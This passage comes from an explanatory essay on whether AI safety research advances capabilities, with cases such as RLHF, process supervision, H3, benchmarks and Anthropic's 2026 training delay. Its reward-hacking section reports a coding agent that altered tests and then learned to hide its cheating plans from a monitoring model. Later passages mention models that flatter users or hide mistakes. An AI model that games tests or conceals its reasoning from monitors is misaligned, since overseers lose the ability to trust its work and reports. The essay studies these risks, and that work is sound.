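Other researchers soon adopted process supervision because it made models better at mathematics. Paying people to label each step is expensive, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) and several similar projects automated the labelling. A program has a model complete a partly finished solution many times and counts how often the completions reach the right answer. If the success rate drops sharply after a step, that step is probably wrong. *The Periodic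 Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls supervision of intermediate steps an "increasingly important paradigm" for mathematical reasoning. But automatic labels weaken the original safety argument for process supervision, because the model no longer learns from reasoning that a person has approved.

We can't tell from the accounts cited here how much process supervision contributed to the reasoning models that companies began to release in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. *TechCrunch's Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* describes MathGen, Hunter Lightman's team, as instrumental in OpenAI's effort to create these models. Lightman says that MathGen was trying to make models better at mathematics, so by his account it was doing capabilities research. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, told the investment firm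 Sequoia Capital that it followed years of research, much of which "didn't actually pan out".

There is also evidence that developers could do without process reward models. DeepSeek trained R1, the first widely used open reasoning model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models often fail on problems harder than those in the standard datasets, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

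Process supervision therefore made models noticeably better at mathematical reasoning in 2023, but reasoning models would probably have arrived at about the same time without the safety motive. Researchers at DeepMind had already compared process supervision with outcome supervision in 2022, and mathematics was an obvious target for any company that wanted more capable models. Scalable oversight as a whole has probably advanced capabilities less than this case suggests, because methods such as debate help a judge who knows less than the debaters, and ordinary customers rarely need that yet.

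### Interpretability and new architectures

A good explanation of how a model works might also show how to build a better one. The usual example begins with induction heads, small mechanisms that Anthropic's researchers found inside language models. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. If "Hunter Lightman" appears early in an article, the induction head makes "Lightman" a more likely prediction after the next "Hunter". The researchers presented indirect evidence that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

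*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, points out that this finding helped inspire H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language model design from December 2022. Most language models use attention, which compares every word in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation. H3 relies mostly on state space models, which carry a running summary through the text, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the computation. Earlier state space models were bad at language. H3's designers tested them on small artificial tasks, including one based on induction heads, found that they were poor at recalling earlier words, and changed the design to fix this.

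Others doubt that interpretability has meaningfully advanced capabilities. In 2022 Hendrycks wrote that it had not helped researchers improve models and was not affecting capabilities research, though he excluded broader studies, such as those of how performance grows with scale. A commenter replying to the case study on H3 knew of several papers that credited interpretability for an advance, but of none whose advance had been used in the best models or kept working as models grew. The commenter warned that a single lasting success could have a very large effect, so past failures are only weak reassurance.

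This sceptical view now looks slightly too strong. Mamba, a state space design from 2023, borrowed part of its structure from H3, and its designers also tested it on an induction-heads task. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. But work on state space models began before anyone had described induction heads, and researchers would have continued it anyway because they wanted to process long texts with less compute. Interpretability research provided a useful test and perhaps saved some time.

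Interpretability research could have more influence on capabilities if developers start to use its tools during training. OpenAI's reported talks with Goodfire suggest that it expects the tools to be valuable, though it might want them only for debugging or monitoring.

### Fixing reward hacking

Reward hacking is a newer case in which safety and commercial aims are hard to separate. A coding agent that learns to alter the tests instead of fixing the program worries safety researchers and also fails at the task it was given.

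In 2025 OpenAI researchers tried to stop a coding agent from cheating by having a second model read its written reasoning and penalise plans to cheat. The agent became more capable and better behaved with a modest amount of this training, but with more of it the agent learned to hide its plans and still cheated at a significant rate.

Capabilities improved because an agent that can't cheat has to learn to program. Any company selling coding agents would have looked for a way to stop the cheating, so safety researchers can only have sped up the improvement slightly. Their more distinctive contribution was probably the warning that agents might hide their cheating, since a company that checked only for visible cheating might have thought it had solved the problem.

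### Evaluations that became training targets

Safety researchers also build tests, and developers may then train models to pass them. In 2024 OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses severe risks, helped produce SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The team wanted to track how well models could act on their own. Companies soon began advertising their scores as evidence of how well their products could program, and raising those scores became a goal.

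The safety team's work probably changed which test companies targeted more than how fast their models improved. The test problems came from an earlier benchmark by university researchers, and companies already wanted better coding models. Without the safety team, they would have competed on a slightly worse test.

MATH is a more direct example of a test becoming training material. Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2021 as a measure of general mathematical ability, with 5,000 problems reserved for testing. Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of those into their training data, leaving only 500 for the final test. They disclosed this, and it was a reasonable way to get more varied problems. They also released all 800,000 of their labels, which other groups could use to train models for any purpose.

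Tests of dangerous abilities could be used in the same way. For example, a hacking challenge that a program can score automatically can be used as it is for reinforcement learning. Companies disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to know how often this happens. Training on a test can also raise a model's score without improving much else, as it did when researchers trained a model on Chatbot Arena questions. A higher score alone would therefore not prove that the test had made models more capable.

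### Adversarial robustness in vision

Research on fooling image classifiers is the clearest example of a large safety field that has done almost nothing to advance capabilities. An attacker alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon. In adversarial training, the most common defence, a program searches for the change that most confuses the classifier, which then learns to label the altered image correctly.

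According to Hendrycks, nearly all methods for improving adversarial robustness fail to improve accuracy on ordinary images, and adversarial training greatly reduces it. Scale has not made models as robust as people. In 2022 no model matched a person's robustness even on MNIST, a very simple set of handwritten digits.

A lack of effort can't explain why research on adversarial robustness hasn't spilled over into capabilities. One paper on the topic had more than 10,000 citations by 2022, while the most-cited paper on detecting unusual inputs had a little over 1,000. The evidence is also stronger than for the other cases, because researchers routinely report accuracy on both ordinary and altered images, so we don't have to guess what would have happened otherwise.

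Text is a partial exception. Hendrycks reports that training a language model on automatically generated attacks does little for its general performance, but that training on difficult examples written by people does seem to improve it. Such examples are probably closer to what users submit than slightly altered photographs are.

### When capabilities research improves safety

Capabilities research has also improved safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of it. Researchers developed it mainly to make models more accurate with less labelled data, but it also made them more robust and better at detecting unusual inputs. Pretraining had similar benefits.

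Not every advance in capabilities improves safety. Mixup, a common technique that trains a classifier on blends of two images, can make the classifier worse at detecting unusual inputs and at judging its own confidence. Ouyang and colleagues began by noting that larger language models do not automatically follow a user's intentions better.

General progress has also made earlier safety methods practical. OpenAI tried RLHF on language models in 2017, but the prototype used an older kind of network and the results did not justify a larger version. The method became useful after better language models arrived. Christiano had also expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with a medium-sized version of GPT-3, but later judged that they needed models about 100 times as large. Christiano's own favourite argument against the importance of early RLHF research is that, if the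 follow-up work had to wait for larger models anyway, safety researchers could have worked on something else and adopted RLHF when others developed it.

Advances in capabilities also help safety research, which makes the overall effect of safety research harder to estimate. For example, RLHF made language models more profitable, which paid for larger models, and these made research on debate possible. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how dangerous the larger models are and how well debate works, and neither is known.

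### Spillover and what customers want

Safety research seems more likely to advance capabilities when its goal is close to something customers would pay for. The table compares the main cases and calibration.

| Research | Would customers pay for it? | Effect on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Large gain in usefulness, little on older benchmarks |
| Process supervision | Yes, for mathematics and coding | Clear gain in 2023, uncertain since |
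| Preventing reward hacking | Yes | Gain in experiments |
| Interpretability | Only indirectly | Small, through new designs |
| Robustness of image classifiers | Some would | None or negative |
| Calibration | Yes | Almost none |

The bottom two rows don't fit well. Makers of self-driving cars want vision systems that work in unusual conditions, and Tesla has collected large amounts of driving data to get them. But adversarial training reduces a classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Doctors and lawyers would value a chatbot whose confidence matched how often it was right, but researchers can often correct a model's confidence without making it better at the underlying task.

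Demand alone therefore doesn't produce spillover; the method must also change how a model performs on ordinary tasks, as RLHF did by training models on the kinds of requests customers send. Demand explains how quickly a useful method spreads and how much money it attracts.

H3 is a different kind of exception. No customer was asking for an account of induction heads, but the idea helped people design something that customers did want. The rule would also have been hard to apply to RLHF in 2017, when researchers used it to train simulated robots to do backflips. Someone judging the project by its likely customers could have concluded that it was harmless.

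The famous cases probably also exaggerate the pattern, since a safety method used in a popular product attracts far more attention than one that nobody uses. Commercial demand increases the total spillover but reduces the part that safety researchers caused. When customers want something more, companies use it more widely, but they would also have developed it sooner themselves.

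## Should safety researchers avoid work that advances capabilities?

Researchers who want to reduce harm from AI disagree about how much a capabilities externality should count against a project. Some try to avoid externalities altogether, while others accept them in return for a large enough gain in safety. Some people think safety can't be separated from capabilities in modern AI, and others want to speed up certain capabilities on purpose. Much of the disagreement is about how much a project speeds up AI and how much risk an extra year of preparation would remove, and nobody has measured either one well.

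### Choosing problems without side effects

Hendrycks and Woodside want safety researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities as far as they can. Companies and most of the machine-learning field already work on capabilities, so one more person adds little, while far fewer people work on safety. Hendrycks and Woodside also identify more than a dozen lines of safety research, such as detecting unusual inputs, that can progress without making models more capable in general. A researcher who can choose one of these has little reason to choose work that also advances capabilities.

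Hendrycks agrees that the underlying goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, so a project that advanced safety hugely and capabilities only a tiny amount would be worthwhile in principle. But he doesn't think researchers should choose projects by estimating that balance. The estimates are very uncertain, and researchers have strong incentives to conclude that capabilities work is justified, since it attracts money and jobs. A rule against advancing capabilities is harder to bend. Similarly, someone who believes that lying is occasionally right may still do better by never lying.

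The rule has limits. Hendrycks and Woodside don't count it as a capabilities externality when a safer system is simply easier to sell. Someone who objected to every possible acceleration would also have to stop discussing AI risk in public, because that draws attention, and perhaps investment, to AI.

The argument that capabilities research is not neglected also counts against a rule of avoiding work that advances it. If thousands of well-funded people are trying to make models more capable, a safety researcher's accidental contribution will usually make little difference. This is a good reason not to take up capabilities research for its own sake, but it also means that side effects on capabilities are a weak reason to turn down a valuable safety project.

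### Accepting a side effect for a larger gain

Christiano argued against Hendrycks's position in an online exchange soon after ChatGPT came out. He thinks refusing all work with capabilities externalities would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety for small delays. Researchers make progress largely by solving current models' problems, and companies usually want those problems solved too. On this view, even honesty research has an externality, because firms hesitate to build products on a chatbot that confidently states falsehoods. Hendrycks replied that making a product more valuable is different from making a model more capable in general, so the two were partly using different definitions.

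Christiano would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities progress than one unit of safety progress alone, if a unit of either takes about the same labour. He guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored the side effects of their work, they would speed up overall AI progress by less than 1%. He estimated that adding 10% more capabilities researchers might speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power also limits progress. Safety researchers should have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to speed it up.

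That estimate is an average, and projects probably vary in their effect on capabilities as much as papers vary in citations. The dispute over RLHF, for example, is about one method. A field that adds less than 1% to capabilities overall could still contain a project that a careful researcher would not have published.

Christiano is more sympathetic to a narrower rule against building larger models sooner just to study their safety problems sooner. Such work is likely to accelerate capabilities more, because the researchers are aiming to do so. They could also wait and do the same research when such models arrive anyway, whereas researchers who refuse any work that advances capabilities as a side effect may never do some kinds of useful research.

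### Can anyone separate the two?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a 2023 interview that progress on capabilities had helped make AI systems safer, and that progress on safety had also advanced capabilities. One reason someone might think so is that the same interpretability tool could help a safety researcher look for deception and help an engineer find out why a network performs badly.

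Companies may also run into safety problems while pursuing ordinary commercial goals. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (Sotala, 2022) gives the example of InstructGPT, which would respond with confident nonsense to questions it lacked the information to answer. Even a company that only wanted accurate answers would have to learn how to detect and prevent this.

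Christiano argues that we should ask how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. A smarter model may better understand that people don't want it to harm them, but the weaker model before it could not have killed everyone, so getting the smarter one sooner doesn't reduce that danger. He makes an exception for accidents that a smarter model might avoid, such as misreading a military crisis, but he thinks these are a small part of the total risk.

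Hendrycks accepts that safety and capabilities are hard to separate in theory, but says researchers can separate them in practice by measuring both. Past research supports him on the robustness of image classifiers, but not on reward hacking. The claim that nobody can separate safety from capabilities is therefore too general, and it is convenient for a company that wants to describe all its research as safety research.

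### Speeding up capabilities on purpose

Sotala argues for capabilities research in general, because researchers can't align advanced AI without knowing how it will work. Much alignment research on language models, for example, was impossible until language models existed. If everyone delayed capabilities research, it might advance in a sudden burst later, when computing power was more plentiful, and safety researchers would have less time with the most relevant systems.

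A reply to Sotala's post points out that this works only if more capabilities research now makes later development more gradual. Otherwise, safety researchers just lose a few years of working time. Another reply compares ten years of preparation, in which the right kind of AI system is available only for the last two, with six years in which it is available throughout. If a year with the right system is worth *k* years without it, the two periods are worth 8 + 2*k* and 6*k*, so the shorter one is better only if *k* is more than 2. That could be true for work on a model's internals, but it seems unlikely for writing laws or training new researchers.

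More recent proposals are narrower. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, two AI safety researchers, argue that people may eventually need to hand safety research over to AI systems, and that this would be less dangerous with less capable systems. Those systems would have to be broadly aligned and good at both AI research and conceptual questions whose answers can't be checked. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore suggest speeding up progress on the skills that safety research needs while advancing general capabilities as little as possible. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has suggested improving AI systems' strategic competence so that they could help bring about a pause in AI development if one were needed, but warns that this could also make things worse.

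Critics doubt that anyone can improve these skills without also advancing capabilities. A model that could reason well about questions without checkable answers would help safety researchers, but it would also help companies invent new training methods. Asking a model to think step by step seemed like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to the reasoning models that companies now sell.

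Defenders of such work reply that training on one subject often does little to improve performance on others. Someone could make a model far better at Ainu, a language with very few speakers, without making it much better at debating ethics in English. Companies also spend so much on improving AI research skills that an outsider would add little. By the same reasoning, outsiders should worry more about advancing dangerous skills that companies are not trying to build, such as finding flaws in the safeguards around a model.

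Researchers could partly settle this by training a model on philosophical arguments, or on past debates about safety strategy, and checking whether it also got better at designing experiments or new network architectures. If it didn't, that would be reassuring about that dataset, but other groups could still use the training technique for different purposes.

### Racing for the sake of safety

Some people apply a similar argument to whole companies. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, describes a plan that the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Safety-minded companies would advance as fast as possible, build very powerful AI well before anyone else, and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin objects that in practice this is the same plan pursued by people who simply want their own side to win.

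Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company's "Race to the Top" means setting an example that puts pressure on other companies to be responsible, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. But he admits that the example has more influence when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that other companies will copy the racing along with the good practices, and that by Amodei's account a company can still set an example from second place. Amodei's argument is strongest for practices that rivals can easily copy. It is much weaker if even the best current practice falls well short of what is needed, as Mowshowitz believes.

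### A simple decision rule

Christiano suggests subtracting from a project's safety progress some multiple of the amount by which it speeds up AI. We can write this as a rule. Suppose a project cuts the risk of catastrophe by *d* percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by *t* years. If *v* is the number of percentage points of risk that an extra year of preparation would remove, the project is worth doing when

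d > t × v

If *v* is one percentage point, bringing AI forward by a week loses 1/52 of a point, or about 0.02. The table gives the loss for other illustrative values of *v*.

| Risk removed by an extra year (*v*) | Cost of one day | Cost of one week | Cost of one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 1 point | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 10 points | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

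Suppose the student's method for reducing falsehoods cuts risk by 0.05 points but also improves mathematical reasoning, which brings dangerous AI forward by a week. The method is worth developing only if *v* is below 2.6. Two researchers who agree on everything about the method could therefore still disagree about whether to develop it, if one thinks *v* is 1 and the other thinks it is 5.

Reasonable people could choose very different values of *v*. In an earlier essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If the risk were 20% and two more years would halve it, *v* would be 5. Someone who thinks researchers would waste most of the extra time should choose a much lower value. If the delay let a less careful developer catch up, or if Sotala is right about sudden bursts, *v* could be negative, and acceleration would be a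 benefit.

*d* can be negative too. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a forum post, points out that a company can't profitably sell a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Research that fixed such obvious failures could make a company more willing to deploy a system with less obvious dangers, so an estimate of *d* has to include how developers would respond.

If dangerous AI is three years away and safety researchers who ignore externalities make progress 1% faster, they bring it forward by about 11 days. That adds 0.03 points of risk when *v* is 1 and 0.3 points when *v* is 10. Anyone who thinks safety research as a whole is worth doing presumably expects it to reduce risk by more than that. Christiano's position therefore holds even if *v* is fairly high, provided his estimate of the acceleration is about right.

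### When many researchers reason alike

A trade that looks good for one researcher can look worse when many make it. Suppose 100 researchers each expect to cut risk by 0.03 points and bring AI forward by a week. With *v* at 1, each project appears to gain about 0.01 points after subtracting the harm from acceleration. If all the effects add up, the group cuts risk by 3 points and loses 1.9 through acceleration. But if half of the safety results duplicate one another, the group cuts risk by only 1.5 points and makes things worse overall. The accelerations may also overlap, since two teams that find the same trick speed up AI only once.

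Another problem is that if ten teams could each release the same risky method and nine decide against it, the team with the most optimistic estimate will still release it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it supports Hendrycks's preference for a fixed rule, or at least for asking someone outside the project to check the estimate.

Researchers often say that if they don't do a piece of work, someone else soon will. *Project Proposal*, a forum post on trading off capabilities and safety, calls this the best argument for not worrying much about externalities, and suggests that someone else will probably do the same work within six months. Its author avoided several ambitious capabilities projects, and other people completed them soon afterwards. The post also warns that researchers may accept the argument because they want to continue their work.

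The same reasoning lowers a project's estimated benefit as well as its estimated harm. If another group would have published the student's method six months later, the student speeds up AI by less than it appears, but the world also gets the safety gain only six months early. The argument favours a project only if others would have found the capabilities part anyway but missed the safety part.

### What a six-week delay achieves

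In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

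The delay probably postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate of only two to three days from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figure is small because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. With *v* at 1, two and a half days are worth about 0.007 points, so better security and alignment could easily matter more than the time gained.

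Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead over its rivals and still make little difference to when anyone builds dangerous AI. Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic would otherwise have done. One commenter asked whether the announcement was safetywashing, since the company might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

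A single paper could matter even if delaying a frontier model for six weeks matters very little. The delay affects one stage of work at one company, which can make up some of the lost time by using results from research it continues in the meantime. Anyone can use a published idea in every later model, and nobody can withdraw it. But most papers have no noticeable effect on frontier models, and another group might soon have found the same idea. A paper could therefore bring capabilities forward by far less than two days or, in rare cases, by far more.

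Anthropic's other new policy is a better guide to which papers might matter. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this policy throughout a rapid advance in AI would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

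The shorter wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model and slows research itself. Similarly, a safety paper that makes AI systems better at doing AI research could speed up AI progress much more than one that only improves a finished product. Even so, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Its effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

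### Publish, delay, share privately or withhold

A researcher who has already found something risky can still decide who gets to see it.

| Choice | Who can use the result | Scrutiny | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Everyone | Open to any critic | Full |
| Delay | Everyone, later | Postponed | At risk if someone else publishes first |
| Share privately | Chosen groups | Only from those groups | Little outside them |
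| Withhold | The researcher's own group | Almost none | None |

Under the decision rule, a method that shouldn't be published may still be worth sharing privately. Suppose the student's group finds a method that would cut risk by 0.05 points if published, but would bring dangerous AI forward by four weeks. With *v* at 1, the acceleration would raise risk by 0.08 points, so publishing would be a mistake. If the group shared the method with only a few safety teams, it might cut risk by 0.03 points and bring AI forward by one week, adding 0.02 points of risk. Sharing it would then be worthwhile, as long as none of those teams passed it on to colleagues who work on capabilities.

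Publishing a safety method lets outsiders find its mistakes. A method that fails against a determined attacker is worse than no method if developers rely on it, and its inventors may not be the best people to notice the flaw. Other companies also have to learn about a method before they can adopt it, which is why Amodei's strategy depends on publishing safety techniques.

Delaying publication is most useful if someone uses the time. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately and publish once the company has had a chance to fix it. Safety researchers could do the same with a new jailbreak. Delay is less useful for a training method with nothing to fix, where it mainly postpones the acceleration of capabilities. Company researchers already face delays, as at Google DeepMind, but if a doctoral student waits six months, another group could publish the same result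 first, just before the student applies for jobs.

How well private sharing works depends heavily on who receives the result. Safety teams at frontier companies can test a method on the best models, but they work alongside people who could use it to make the next model more capable. Sharing a result with only one company might also give that company an advantage over its competitors. Readers outside the group have to trust a summary, much as they do with METR's redacted assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic.

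The main drawbacks of withholding research are that it gets less scrutiny and the researchers get less credit. *Project Proposal* discusses MIRI, a non-profit institute that was keeping some of its research secret. It describes MIRI's reasons as sensible but notes that few machine-learning researchers had heard of the institute or took it seriously. It suggests that a successful paper could be worth some risk of advancing capabilities, because the field's opinion of safety concerns affects which policies are possible. If a project is so dangerous that nobody else should see the results, it is usually better not to start it, since secret research can help only the people who have access to it.

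Researchers can also publish part of a result, for example by reporting that a model has a dangerous ability without explaining how they elicited it. This offers less protection than it seems to, because other groups have a better idea where to look once they know that something works. Choosing a publication policy before the project starts helps, because nobody yet has an exciting result to give up.

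### As AI systems do more of the research

AI systems are doing a growing share of research and speeding it up, as METR found at Anthropic, which makes the argument for advancing selected capabilities more attractive. If AI systems could do good alignment research, thousands of copies could work on it at once, and the safety gain might far exceed that of any single paper. Current models are much more useful for running safety experiments than models from a year or two ago.

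Safety researchers would still have to trust the results. A model that flatters its users or hides mistakes could produce a convincing but wrong alignment method, and people can't easily test a method meant for systems more powerful than any they have. Critics therefore argue that aligning AI systems that do research is at least as urgent as making them more capable, and that work on problems such as models recognising when they are being tested would help with much less risk. Defenders can answer that a more capable model would speed up this work too.

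Better AI also can't speed up some kinds of preparation much. It won't halve the time Congress takes to pass a bill, and negotiating a treaty or building ways to verify it takes time as well. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) treats alignment and slowing AI down as alternative uses of money and effort. A week of acceleration should seem worse to someone who mainly expects laws or treaties to prevent a catastrophe than to someone who expects AI-assisted research to prevent it.

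If AI systems can rediscover most ideas quickly, withholding a paper delays its use by less, so both *t* and the benefit of secrecy shrink. But a method that makes AI systems better at research can have a compounding effect, because those systems then help to build their successors. Automation may also increase the amount of safety research done in a week, which would raise *v*, at least for work that AI systems can do.

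Companies also have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research in practice. Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts only research aimed at improving capabilities, so its staff could presumably use a new model for safety research straight away. Someone will have to decide which category applies when an AI agent works on reward hacking or teaches another model to reason about philosophy. Companies could reduce the temptation to choose the convenient label by letting outside evaluators inspect those decisions and by measuring how the research affected both safety and capabilities.
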